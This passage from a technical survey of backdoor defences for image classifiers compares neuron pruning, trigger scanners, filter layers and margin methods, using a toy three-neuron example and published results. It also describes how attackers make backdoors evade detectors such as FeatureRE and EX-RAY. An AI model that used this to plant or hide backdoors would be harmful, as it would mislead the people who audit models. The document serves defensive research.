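However, a more thorough search for damaging perturbations can make the repair worse. Against the blended attack, the method pruned 233 neurons with one search step per round, which left an attack success rate of 0.46%. With ten steps it pruned 296 neurons, yet the attack still succeeded 31.34% of the time. Wu and Wang explain that a strong perturbation makes too many neurons sensitive, which hides the backdoor neurons among them. A defender would not notice the failure from clean accuracy, which was higher after the worse repair (94.28% against 93.44%).

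### What perturbation predicts for shared neurons

A shared neuron is active on clean target-class images, so the dormancy assumption does not hold for it. It may still be inactive on images of the other classes, where a perturbation could activate it. With a few extra assumptions, the three-neuron example shows what the mask objective would do in that case.

Suppose neurons A, B and C all output 0 on clean images of other classes, where the rival is the correct class and scores 3. On these images, the neuron being tested has a weighted input of 2 and a bias of −2. With ε = 0.4, a perturbation can raise its output to 1.6. On clean target-class images, B's weighted input is 4 and C's is 2. The table shows the objective when the method perturbs and masks only the neuron named.

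| Neuron | Number of classes | Objective if kept | Objective if pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in network one (backdoor only) | 10 | 0.179 | 0.075 |
| B in network two (shared) | 10 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| B in network two (shared) | 43 | 0.184 | 0.078 |

Pruning C is clearly better. With ten classes, pruning B helps the other nine classes almost exactly as much as it harms the target class. With 43 classes, as in the German traffic-sign data, the target class has so little weight in the average that pruning B is much better, even though the repaired network would then no longer recognise clean target-class images.

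This calculation uses no triggered images, so a harmless neuron that helps recognise the target class would get the same result if it had the same values. The method could also miss B. If B's weighted input were 0 on images of other classes, no perturbation within the budget could activate it on those images. The method would then be unlikely to prune B, and the backdoor would survive.

Wu and Wang's perturbation method removed the clean-label SIG backdoor while average accuracy fell by only 0.24 points. This is a better result than Riaño and colleagues' argument that a clean-label trigger creates no dormant neuron might suggest. Unless accuracy on other classes improved, accuracy on the target class fell by no more than about 2.4 points. This SIG backdoor must therefore have depended on neurons that could be removed with little loss of accuracy on the target class.

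*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reports that Adversarial Neuron Pruning failed against the FC attack, whose backdoor features collide with clean ones. After pruning, the attack still succeeded 74.75% of the time, and clean accuracy was only 81.97%. The method had evidently removed useful neurons without removing the backdoor.

The effect of pruning also depends on the layer. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced attack success from 99.99% to 0.43% by pruning two of the 48 convolutional neurons, and clean accuracy stayed at 99.04%. When they instead pruned only the fully connected layer that follows, removing 150 of its 512 neurons, the attack still succeeded 4.42% of the time and clean accuracy fell to 92.48%. They suggest the neurons for a simple trigger tend to be in the early layers.

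### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* brings out the backdoor by making the network forget its normal task. Magnitude-based pruning later used a similar suppression step. With θ for the network's weights, the procedure is:

1. **Unlearn.** Change θ to maximise the loss on a small set of clean images, until the network classifies them badly. Call the resulting weights θ̂.
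2. **Recover.** Hold θ̂ fixed and give each filter a mask between 0 and 1. Choose the masks m to minimise the loss on the same images with weights m · θ̂.
3. **Prune.** Remove the filters with the lowest masks from the original network.

Recovery can only turn down whole filters, whereas unlearning can change each weight separately, so the masks cannot restore what unlearning removed. They can improve accuracy only by turning down filters that interfere with clean classification, which should include those that push images towards the target class. Across 12 attacks, the method reduced average attack success from 96.34% to 5.03%. It was less reliable when the attacker had poisoned few images.

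In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) made backdoored networks unlearn either clean or triggered images and added up the weight changes in each neuron. In the last convolutional layer, the neurons that changed most when the network unlearned clean images also tended to change most when it unlearned triggered ones. This is evidence against the natural explanation that unlearning erases the clean task and leaves the backdoor neurons largely unchanged.

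Lin and colleagues found that unlearning clean images mainly raised these neurons' activations on triggered images, and they infer that the extra activity drowns out the clean features. If so, recovery could still find the backdoor, because the masks would turn down the neurons that unlearning had amplified. But a large change would not show that a neuron serves only the backdoor, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons may also contribute to clean accuracy.

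They tested how much useful function these neurons contain. Starting with the neurons that changed most, they set weights to zero until attack success was at most 0.05%. The networks started with clean accuracy between 91% and 93.5%. Across four attacks, it fell to between 69.5% and 76.4% when they erased every weight in the selected neurons, and to between 80.9% and 83.1% when they erased only the 70% of weights that had changed most within the selected group. Deleting whole neurons evidently removed many weights that the clean task needed but the backdoor did not.

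Recovery has another weakness when the target class depends on a shared neuron, because it keeps filters based on how useful they are in the damaged network. Suppose unlearning changes neuron B in network two so much that B no longer helps recognise the target class. The last step then removes B from the original network, even though the target class still depends on it there.

### Optimized Neuron Pruning

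Li, Yu and Yi treat the conflict between keeping clean accuracy and removing the backdoor as a search problem, because some neurons fall in the first quadrant of their loss-change plot. Their defence, Optimized Neuron Pruning, uses reinforcement learning to train a program called an agent. Each of the agent's actions prunes a set of neurons, and the agent learns from a numerical reward.

The agent works on a graph of the layer, in which each node is a filter. For filter i, the researchers record a vector qᵢ of the sizes of its connections to each channel in the previous layer. They join filters i and j with an edge if

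(qᵢ · qⱼ) / (‖qᵢ‖ ‖qⱼ‖) > a chosen threshold

and the largest connection exceeds a second threshold. Backdoor filters tend to connect strongly to backdoor filters in the previous layer, so they should have similar vectors and end up close together in the graph. Each node also stores the distribution of its filter's average activations over a set of images.

A graph neural network combines information from neighbouring nodes and gives each filter a probability of removal. The agent samples the filters to prune, the researchers delete those filters' nodes and edges, and the process repeats. Pruning starts with the last convolutional layers and works backwards. No published test omits the graph, so it is unclear how much the graph adds to the search.

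After each step, the reward is

exp(−CLC) − exp(−λ · BLC)

CLC and BLC are the changes in clean loss and backdoor loss caused by that step, and λ is 5 for CIFAR-10. Pruning a neuron that affects neither loss gives a reward of 0. Pruning C in network one leaves the clean loss unchanged and raises the backdoor loss by 1, so the reward is 0.99. With ten classes, pruning B in network two raises the average clean loss by 0.1 and the backdoor loss by 2.74, so the reward is 0.90.

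The agent would therefore prune a pure backdoor neuron if one exists. If none does, it would prune the shared neuron and sacrifice the target class, which would lower the reward by only about a tenth. The reward also does not fall once the attack has failed. After pruning C in network one, the agent could still receive a reward of 0.90 for pruning B, because that would raise the backdoor loss further. The limit on the agent's steps is therefore important. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the agent pruned 136 neurons, while Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and Channel Lipschitz Pruning each removed 33. Li, Yu and Yi acknowledge that some of the 136 were unnecessary.

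Calculating the backdoor loss requires a trigger. The researchers reconstruct one for each class with the method from Neural Cleanse and use the smallest, treating its class as the target. They compared this with using the attacker's original trigger, which a real defender would not have. The figures are averages over six attacks with 1% of the clean training data:

| Dataset and trigger | ASR after pruning | Loss of clean accuracy |
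|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reconstructed | 1.3% | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, original | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, reconstructed | 2.4% | 1.7 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, original | 1.1% | 0.9 points |

The reconstructed triggers were good enough for the search to work, even against triggers that cover the whole image. But the researchers used some knowledge of the attacks. They normally pruned only the last two blocks of ResNet-18, but pruned all four for the blended and WaNet attacks because those triggers cover the whole image. A defender who did not know the attack could not choose between the two settings on this basis. Even a clean network has a smallest reconstructed trigger, so the defender would also need separate evidence of a backdoor before starting the search.

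### Invertible pruning masks

Most pruning defences remove some neurons and check whether the backdoor is gone. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, also check whether the backdoor survives when only the neurons needed for clean classification are removed. Their method allows for neurons that both clean classification and the backdoor use.

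Each neuron has a mask value a and a selection value s, both between 0 and 1. With sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the pruning mask and its inverse are

mask = sig(20(a − 0.5)) + s · sig(20(0.5 − a))

inverse = sig(20(0.5 − a)) + s · sig(20(a − 0.5))

If s is close to 0, the mask keeps the neurons that the inverse removes, and vice versa. If s is close to 1, both keep the neuron. This matches the roles in network one of the three-neuron example:

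| Neuron | a | s | Mask | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean class only) | 1 | 0 | Keep | Remove |
| B (shared) | any | 1 | Keep | Keep |
| C (backdoor only) | 0 | 0 | Remove | Keep |

With the mask, the clean image scores 4 and the triggered image scores 2, so only the clean image receives the target label. The inverse mask swaps the two scores.

The defender has no triggered images, so the method creates substitutes from clean ones while it learns the masks:

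1. **Initialise.** Choose a and s so that the masked network agrees with the original on clean images and the inverse-masked network disagrees with it.
2. **Perturb the images.** Change each clean image until the original network gives it a different label and the inverse-masked network gives it the same new label.
3. **Update the masks.** Adjust a and s so that the masked network gives the perturbed images their original labels again, while the conditions from steps 1 and 2 continue to hold.
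4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3.

The inverse mask removes neurons needed only for the clean task, so any perturbation that works in step 2 has to use the remaining neurons, which should include the backdoor's. Dunnett and colleagues found that more of the perturbed images were usually classified as the target class than chance would predict. Attack success after the repair was lower when the share of images classified this way was higher. The initial step was important against some attacks. In one test on traffic signs, leaving it out raised the IAD attack's success rate after repair from 1.1% to 56.1%.

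A penalty limits how many neurons the method may prune. Across the tests, about 0.2% to 13% of selection values were below 0.5, so the method treated at least 87% of the neurons as shared. This protects clean accuracy, but it cannot repair network two, where the backdoor and the target class both depend on B.

The tests covered all 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table gives median results with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. Accuracy loss is a percentage of the original accuracy.

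| Defence | ASR: 2 | ASR: 10 | ASR: 100 | Accuracy loss: 2 | Accuracy loss: 10 | Accuracy loss: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 71.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 17.3% | 9.8% | 6.5% |

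Invertible masks were the most effective of the four methods against the attacks, but they also reduced accuracy the most. With two images per class, a network that started at 90% accuracy would end at about 74%, although Dunnett and colleagues call the additional loss marginal. With ten images per class, fine-pruning suppressed the attacks almost as well and reduced accuracy less.

The method also restores correct answers, which is a stronger result than blocking the attack. With ten images per class, the median network recovered 71.5% of its original accuracy on triggered images, compared with 43.9% for fine-pruning. The attack success rate does not measure this difference, because a triggered image that receives some other wrong label also counts as a failed attack.

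The method also has clear failures. On ImageNette, a small set of larger photographs, the *BadNets* backdoor still worked 90.1% of the time with ten clean images per class and 63.0% with 100. In a transformer trained on traffic signs, the IAD backdoor still worked at least 67% of the time.

Dunnett and colleagues also let an attacker query the repaired networks without limit and add a new perturbation to the triggered images. In six of ten cases, the networks then assigned the target label to more than half of these images. Some of that success may come from the perturbations alone. Two repair methods based on fine-tuning were also vulnerable.

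### Comparing data, assumptions and shared neurons

All four defences need correctly labelled clean images, but they make different assumptions about how to expose the backdoor. The last column of the table is derived from their objectives and the three-neuron example because no experiment isolates this case.

| Defence | Clean images tested | What must expose the backdoor | If the backdoor and target class both need a neuron |
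|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 50 to 5,000 | Small changes to the weights | Prunes it if perturbation can activate it on other classes |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | A small set | Forgetting the clean task | Prunes it if unlearning destroys its clean function |
| Optimized Neuron Pruning | 50 to 2,500 | A reconstructed trigger | Usually prunes it, because the reward favours removing the backdoor |
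| Invertible masks | 2 to 100 per class | Image changes that work without the clean-only neurons | Keeps it and the backdoor, or prunes it and damages the class |

Optimized Neuron Pruning was also the slowest of the three methods that Li, Yu and Yi timed. On one *BadNets* network, it took 6 minutes 27 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 11 seconds for Reconstructive Neuron Pruning and 45 seconds for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. All three were much quicker than retraining from scratch, which took over an hour.

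Published success rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on who ran the test. The table gives the average attack success rate that remains on CIFAR-10 after applying each of the two methods that several groups have repeated.

| Test | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Li, Yu and Yi | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | 36.5% | 29.3% |

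Differences between the attacks do not explain the whole gap between the studies' results. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the blended attack still succeeded 0.5% of the time in Wu and Wang's test and 84.9% of the time in Lin and colleagues' test, even though the defender in the second test had five times as many clean images. Lin and colleagues also poisoned twice as large a share of the training data and used BackdoorBench's recommended settings. Li, Yu and Yi tuned the competing defences for the best results against different attacks, which a defender without the trigger could not do. When Xu and colleagues limited the accuracy lost through Adversarial Neuron Pruning to two points, the method removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 networks.

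Some settings can also cause too much pruning. On Tiny ImageNet, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced average attack success to 0.02% in Lin and colleagues' test, but clean accuracy fell from 56.2% to 32.2%. In the test by Li, Yu and Yi, it reduced attack success to 2.7%, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Wu and Wang; Li, Yu and Yi; and Dunnett and colleagues report clean accuracy only as an average over all classes, so their results cannot rule out serious damage to the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, misclassifying every image in one of the 200 classes would lower the average by at most half a percentage point.

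## Separating the trigger from the target class without deleting neurons

Pruning removes a neuron's entire activation, but a shared neuron can respond to the trigger and the target class at different strengths. In network two of the three-neuron example, neuron B has an activation of 4 on the triggered image and 2 on the clean one. Capping B at 2 leaves the clean image's target-class logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) at 4 and lowers the triggered image's from 4 to 2. The rival class has a logit of 3, so the attack fails and the network still recognises the target class, a result that no choice of neurons to prune can achieve here.

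A cap fails when the trigger stays within the neuron's natural range. If another clean target-class image gives the activations (0, 3.5, 0), any cap below 3 makes the network misclassify it, and any cap above 3 lets the attack succeed. A cap also doesn't restore neurons that the trigger suppresses. If the trigger lowers the rival's logit from 3 to 1, the attack succeeds even with the target's score capped at 2.

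The defender must also choose the cap carefully, because B is active only on target-class images. With 43 equally common classes, these make up 2.3% of a clean set, so the 95th percentile of B's activations is 0, and capping B at 0 has the same effect as pruning it. The defender would have to examine B's activations on each class separately and set the cap using the class that activates B most.

### Raising one neuron at a time

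Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a 2019 scanner, looks for backdoors by raising the activation of one inner neuron at a time on clean images and checking whether the score of a single class jumps. A jump suggests a possible target class, so ABS then searches for a small patch that makes the model assign images to that class. If it finds one that works reliably, it flags the model.

Suppose an image of another class leaves A, B and C at 0 in network two. Raising B to 4 gives the image the target label, which correctly points to the backdoor. But raising A to 4 has the same effect, although A is unrelated to the trigger. A neuron that strongly represents a class can therefore cause a false positive.

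The patch search does not always correct the mistake, because a patch can contain natural features of the class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an image classifier with no backdoor that labels 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when a 25 × 25 pixel patch covers one corner. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak, and any network that distinguishes the two birds may have a similar trigger.

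Such triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI, a competition to detect backdoored models. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels in the second round, it flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models. A lower limit reduces the false alarms, but some planted triggers were as large as 3,200 pixels.

A trigger that works through many neurons creates the opposite problem. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) point out in *FaceHack* that ABS assumes the trigger activates a single neuron. Their triggers are smiles and photo filters that change the whole face. If 100 neurons each add 0.04 to the target-class score, increasing one neuron's activation tenfold raises its contribution to only 0.4.

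In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues ran ABS on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 20 backdoored models per attack. ABS detected 18 of the BadNets models, 11 of the WaNet models and 3 of the IAD models, and flagged no clean ones. The single-neuron assumption may not explain the misses, because a search for one fixed patch would also work poorly against IAD's changing trigger.

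### Comparing a trigger with the natural difference between classes

EX-RAY is an add-on that reduces false alarms from scanners such as ABS. It checks whether a recovered trigger consists of the same features that normally distinguish the two classes involved. If so, it treats the trigger as natural.

Let g(x) be the activations of image x at a chosen layer, and h the rest of the network. Take an image xᵥ from the victim class, whose label the trigger changes, and an image xₜ from the target class. EX-RAY searches for the smallest mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that satisfies two conditions:

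h((1 − M) · g(xᵥ) + M · g(xₜ)) = target class

h(M · g(xᵥ) + (1 − M) · g(xₜ)) = victim class

Swapping the masked activations between the images must therefore swap their labels. The test has to hold in both directions because a trigger can work by suppressing features of the victim class, which a one-way test would miss.

EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, from clean images of the two classes and another, M₂, from victim-class images with and without the recovered trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

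Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂)

Here β is a threshold between 0 and 1. The trigger also counts as natural if each mask can successfully replace the other at least 80% of the time. If every trigger recovered from a model is natural, EX-RAY classifies the model as clean.

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results from adding EX-RAY to ABS. The triggers in the competition models were either coloured polygons or photo filters.

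| Models | Backdoors found by ABS | Found after EX-RAY | False alarms from ABS | False alarms after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
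| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but among the competition models it also wrongly cleared between 15% and 30% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. Clean models outnumber backdoored ones, so EX-RAY's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of calling every model clean. In the round 4 polygon test, EX-RAY raised accuracy from 44.2% to 85.9%, while calling every model clean would have scored 77.9%.

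Shared neurons can explain some of the lost detections. In network two, a victim-class image gives (0, 0, 0) and a clean target-class image gives (2, 2, 0). If EX-RAY can only exchange whole neurons, it must exchange both A and B to swap the labels of these two images, but only B to swap the labels of the victim image and its triggered version, which gives (0, 4, 0). The second mask lies entirely inside the first, and because of this complete overlap, EX-RAY classifies the planted trigger as natural.

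Liu and colleagues found a real case of this kind, in which EX-RAY judged a backdoored model to be clean. The model's planted trigger was a red polygon, and the victim and target classes differed mainly in having red or white borders.

They also trained a network to give triggered images activations similar to those of clean target-class images. At a moderate setting, ABS with EX-RAY still detected the backdoored model but also flagged 20% of clean models. At a stronger setting it flagged 65% of clean models, which makes the result useless. The attack also lowered clean accuracy, from 89% at the weakest setting to 82%.

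### Masks in feature space

FeatureRE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, searches for the trigger and its internal effect together. They observed that a trigger has to work whatever else an image shows. They infer that it sets certain neurons to nearly fixed values, independently of the other neurons. With a mask m that selects those neurons and a pattern p of their values, the triggered images lie on the hyperplane

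m · a = m · p

where a stands for the layer's activations. The search trains a small network F that alters images, and adjusts m at the same time, to minimise

loss( h((1 − m) · a + m · p), target class )

The pattern p is the average of the masked activations on the altered images. Three constraints keep the solution plausible: F may change each image only slightly, the masked activations must vary little between images, and m may cover about 5% of the layer. The defender does not need to know the target class because the search tries every pair of classes. If a reconstructed trigger works more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE flags the model.

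To repair the model, FeatureRE reverses the sign of every activation in the mask. With ten clean images per class, this reduced average attack success from 96.76% to 0.26%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. But for a shared neuron, reversing the sign is worse than pruning. In network two, reversing B would lower the clean image's score from 4 to 0, while pruning B would lower it only to 2.

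*BAN* could not reproduce FeatureRE's repair for every attack. After the repair, the WaNet and IAD backdoors no longer worked, but a *BadNets* backdoor still succeeded 99.8% of the time and a Bpp backdoor 98.1%.

BAN instead separates the features that the network needs for clean images from the rest. For activations g(x) in the last layer before the output, it chooses a mask m to minimise

loss(h(m · g(x)), y) − loss(h((1 − m) · g(x)), y) + λ|m|

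The features inside the mask should classify clean images well, and those outside it should classify them badly. The penalty λ|m| stops the mask from keeping everything. An earlier method without this penalty detected 5 of 20 *BadNets* models, and adding the penalty raised that to 18.

BAN then perturbs the network's weights in the same way as Adversarial Neuron Pruning and passes on only the features outside the mask. If the predictions concentrate in one class, it flags the model and takes that class as the target. Across three network designs and five attacks on CIFAR-10, with clean models included, its detection accuracy was 97.2%, compared with 72.5% for FeatureRE. To repair a model, BAN fine-tunes it, without using the mask, to classify clean images correctly both with and without the weight perturbation. This reduced average attack success from 99.3% to 2.2% and clean accuracy from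 93.8% to 92.4%.

The masks separate some backdoors poorly. In a *BadNets* model, clean images had a loss of 0.21 with the supposedly benign features and 0.26 with the remaining ones, so the network classified them almost equally well with either set. In a WaNet model, the losses were 0.06 and 2.34. The higher loss may show only that too few features remained to classify anything, because the mask had kept about 90% of them and guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. In a Bpp model, the loss with the remaining features was 2.80, which is better evidence that they actively push the network towards wrong classes.

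### A layer that filters out the trigger

FeatureRE and BAN select whole neurons, but a linear layer can recombine them. Setting B equal to A, which repaired network two earlier, is one such recombination. *Neural Polarizer*, by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, inserts a layer that can learn this kind of operation and leaves all the original weights unchanged. Each of the layer's output channels is a weighted sum of all the input channels, followed by batch normalisation.

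Training the layer requires a substitute for the unknown trigger:

1. For each clean image, take the most likely wrong class as a guess q at the attacker's target.
2. Find a small change to the image that moves the network's prediction towards q.
3. Adjust the layer so that the network classifies both the original and the changed image correctly.
4. Repeat with new guesses and new changes.

With y for the correct class and sₖ for the probability that the network gives class k on the changed image, step 3 minimises

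λ₁ · (clean loss) − λ₂ · ln(1 − s_q) − λ₃ · [ln s_y + ln(1 − max sₖ)]

where the maximum covers all classes except y. The second term discourages the guessed class, and the third rewards the correct one.

With 2,500 clean images, the layer reduced average attack success over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 1.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. In the same comparison, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced attack success only to 23.0% but kept accuracy at 92.8%. A version of the layer given the true target class reduced attack success to 1.2%, with an accuracy of 92.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, the version not given the target class reduced attack success from 89.9% to 2.2% but lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 50.5%.

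Guessing the target label correctly matters more than these averages suggest. In *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the layer against the Trojan attack. When they trained it with a label that was not the attacker's target, the backdoor survived. With random labels, attack success rose and fell during training.

In their solution, the defender first runs each input through the backdoored network without the extra layer, then runs it again with a filter trained for the predicted class. If the attack works, that class is the target class. The simplest version stores a separate filter for every class, while two others feed the class into a single filter. The best of these left an average attack success rate of 0.5% over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 91.8%. The original layer averaged 1.7% and 90.7% on the same attacks.

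The predicted class alone doesn't show whether a trigger is present. Natural target-class images pass through the same filter as triggered ones, so the filter has to distinguish them by their activations.

Zhu and colleagues prove that suitable linear filters exist, provided that different inputs have different features. The proof doesn't apply to the third network described earlier, where a clean target-class image and a triggered image both have the features (2, 2, 0). Even when it applies, the proof guarantees only that the filtered prediction is uncorrelated with the presence of a trigger, so the target class may no longer be recognisable.

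Under a second theorem, the backdoor's success cannot exceed the risk that CNPD minimises, provided the trigger is no larger than the image changes used in training. For CIFAR-10, the limit on those changes is 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white has a size of √27, or about 5.2, so the theorem would not cover it.

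### Pushing activations away from the target class

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, use the target class itself to estimate the trigger's direction. They summarise each class by a prototype, essentially the average activation of its clean images in the last convolutional layer. For class c and target class t, the direction to avoid is

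V = Pₜ − P꜀

In the later layers, they found that this direction aligned well with the shift that the real trigger caused. They then fine-tune the network with the loss

(classification loss) + λ · cos(∇‖g(x) − P꜀‖², V)

The gradient points from the prototype of the image's own class to the image's activations. The cosine is therefore high when the activations lie on the target-class side of that prototype, and training pushes them back.

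This version depends on knowing the target class, which the researchers infer with Neural Cleanse. Another version treats each class as the target in turn. It can also handle attacks that assign a different target to every class, but training takes longer on large datasets.

On CIFAR-10, the version with an inferred target reduced the success rate of a blended attack from 92.9% to 4.9% and that of the clean-label SIG attack from 89.0% to 0.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 7.0 and 5.7 points respectively. In a face recogniser with a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses, attack success fell from 86.2% to 5.0%, but accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, three attacks still succeeded 14% to 21% of the time.

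The three-neuron example suggests a reason for the lost accuracy. If the average image of the victim class gives (0, 0, 0), the direction V in network two is (2, 2, 0), which is 45° from the trigger's shift of (0, 4, 0). The defence therefore penalises A, which carries only class evidence, as much as B. It suppresses everything that makes an image resemble the target class, including features that some clean images of other classes have.

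### Widening the margin

Another option is to leave the trigger's effect in place but make it too weak to change the label. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, lower the target-class logit on clean images of all other classes, so that a trigger must raise it by more to change the prediction.

They first identify the target class by making a copy of the network unlearn its clean task. The class that still receives the highest average log-probability is the suspect, and this was correct in all of their tests. Let c be that class, zₖ the logit of class k and y the correct class. Training then combines ordinary classification loss on images outside class c with two penalties:

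- **Suppression**, for images outside class c: max(0, z꜀ − (highest other logit) + 3)
- **Stability**, for all images: max(0, (highest wrong logit) − z_y + 0.5)

The first penalty falls to zero once the target class trails the leading class by at least 3. This step continues until the network recognises clean images of class c no better than chance, or until the step reaches a fixed limit. The loss of accuracy on the target class is deliberate and temporary.

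The researchers do delete neurons in the next step. They compare the final layer's weights for class c before and after the suppression and disconnect the neurons whose weights changed most. They then fine-tune the network on clean images of every class to restore class c.

Network two can be repaired this way even with B left in place. Lowering the target-class logit by 2 takes it from 4 to 2 on both images, which stops the attack but also stops the network from recognising the clean image. Doubling A's weight then raises the logit back to 4 on the clean image and leaves it at 2 on the triggered one. This works because A responds to evidence of the class that the trigger does not imitate.

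On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used 1% of the test set, or 100 images, as their clean data. Attack success fell from 96.0% to 0.4% for *BadNets* and from 99.7% to 0.2% for SIG, while accuracy dropped by 0.5 and 0.6 points respectively. DFST had resisted several pruning methods. Fine-pruning left its attack success at 100% and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left it at 99.9%, but margin repulsion reduced it to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. The backdoor was therefore separable from useful behaviour, even though pruning had failed to remove it.

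### From shared neurons to shared directions

These results show that two functions can share a neuron and still be separable, but they are hard to separate when their directions are close. Even in network two, erasing the trigger's direction is not enough, because that direction is B's axis and erasing it is the same as pruning B. The successful repair sets B equal to A, which removes the trigger's direction while preserving the target class's, but it requires knowing both directions.

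A linear layer that removes the trigger direction and preserves the target-class direction must amplify some other variation in the activations by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 45°, the factor is 1.4. At the 10° to 17° between triggered and target-class averages in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, it would be between 3.4 and 5.8. At 0°, as in the third network, no linear layer can separate the two directions.

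Moving the repair to an earlier layer, where the trigger may still be distinct, creates other problems. Zhu and colleagues found that inserting their layer near the input lowered clean accuracy, which they think happens because small early changes grow as they pass through the network. FeatureRE's detection accuracy also rose with depth, from 86.5% at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.8% at the last. This is compatible with the trigger merging with the target class in late layers, because FeatureRE looks for features that distinguish triggered images from clean images in general.

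Attackers can deliberately reduce the separation. Wang and colleagues trained a *BadNets* model so that its trigger features would no longer be independent of the others. FeatureRE's detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%, though the attack's success rate also fell from 100% to 93.7% and clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%. The attack's continued high success rate is evidence against their claim that a successful backdoor must keep its features separate in the last convolutional layer.

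Natural triggers indicate more directly what happens when the trigger is itself evidence for the class. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers they had recovered, then searched for new ones. For planted backdoors, the average size of a working trigger grew from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 point. For natural triggers, the average size grew only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

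For most planted backdoors in these tests, the trigger appears separate enough from the target class to allow a repair, although average clean accuracy could again hide greater damage to that class.

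## Testing whether a repaired network is clean

A repaired network can have a low attack success rate (ASR) on the original trigger and high clean accuracy, and still contain a backdoor. In network two of the three-neuron example, the trigger works by raising neuron B to 4. Suppose fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the trigger no longer activates B. The triggered image now gives (0, 0, 0) and the attack fails, while clean target-class images still give (2, 2, 0) and keep their label. But B's weight in the target-class score is unchanged, so any other pattern that raises B above 3 will still make the network predict the target class.

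ASR can also fall because the defence has ruined the network. An early version of Xu and colleagues' code for Adversarial Neuron Pruning produced CIFAR-10 networks with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. These networks still met the criterion for a successful repair, so Xu and colleagues now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its starting value.

### What the same defence does to a network without a backdoor

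Clean accuracy may drop because the defence removed a backdoor, or because the defence harms any network. Xu and colleagues separate the two by running the same defence on the never-poisoned twins described earlier. They call the method TARE, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. With Q for clean accuracy, P for the backdoored network, T for its twin and D for the defence:

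reported cost = Q(P) − Q(D(P))

tare = Q(T) − Q(D(T))

BackdoorBench's software does not allow an attack with no poisoned images, so most twins contain ten. When the researchers bypassed that restriction, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points. For the blended attack, twins with ten poisoned images reached an ASR of 11% to 16%, which was too high, so the researchers used one image instead.

The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, for *BadNets* backdoors on CIFAR-10 over 11 training runs. The Neural Cleanse row covers only the eight runs in which that method removed the backdoor. SAU and I-BAU train the network to resist adversarial changes to images. ABL retrains the network from scratch and then makes it unlearn the examples it fitted most easily.

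| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

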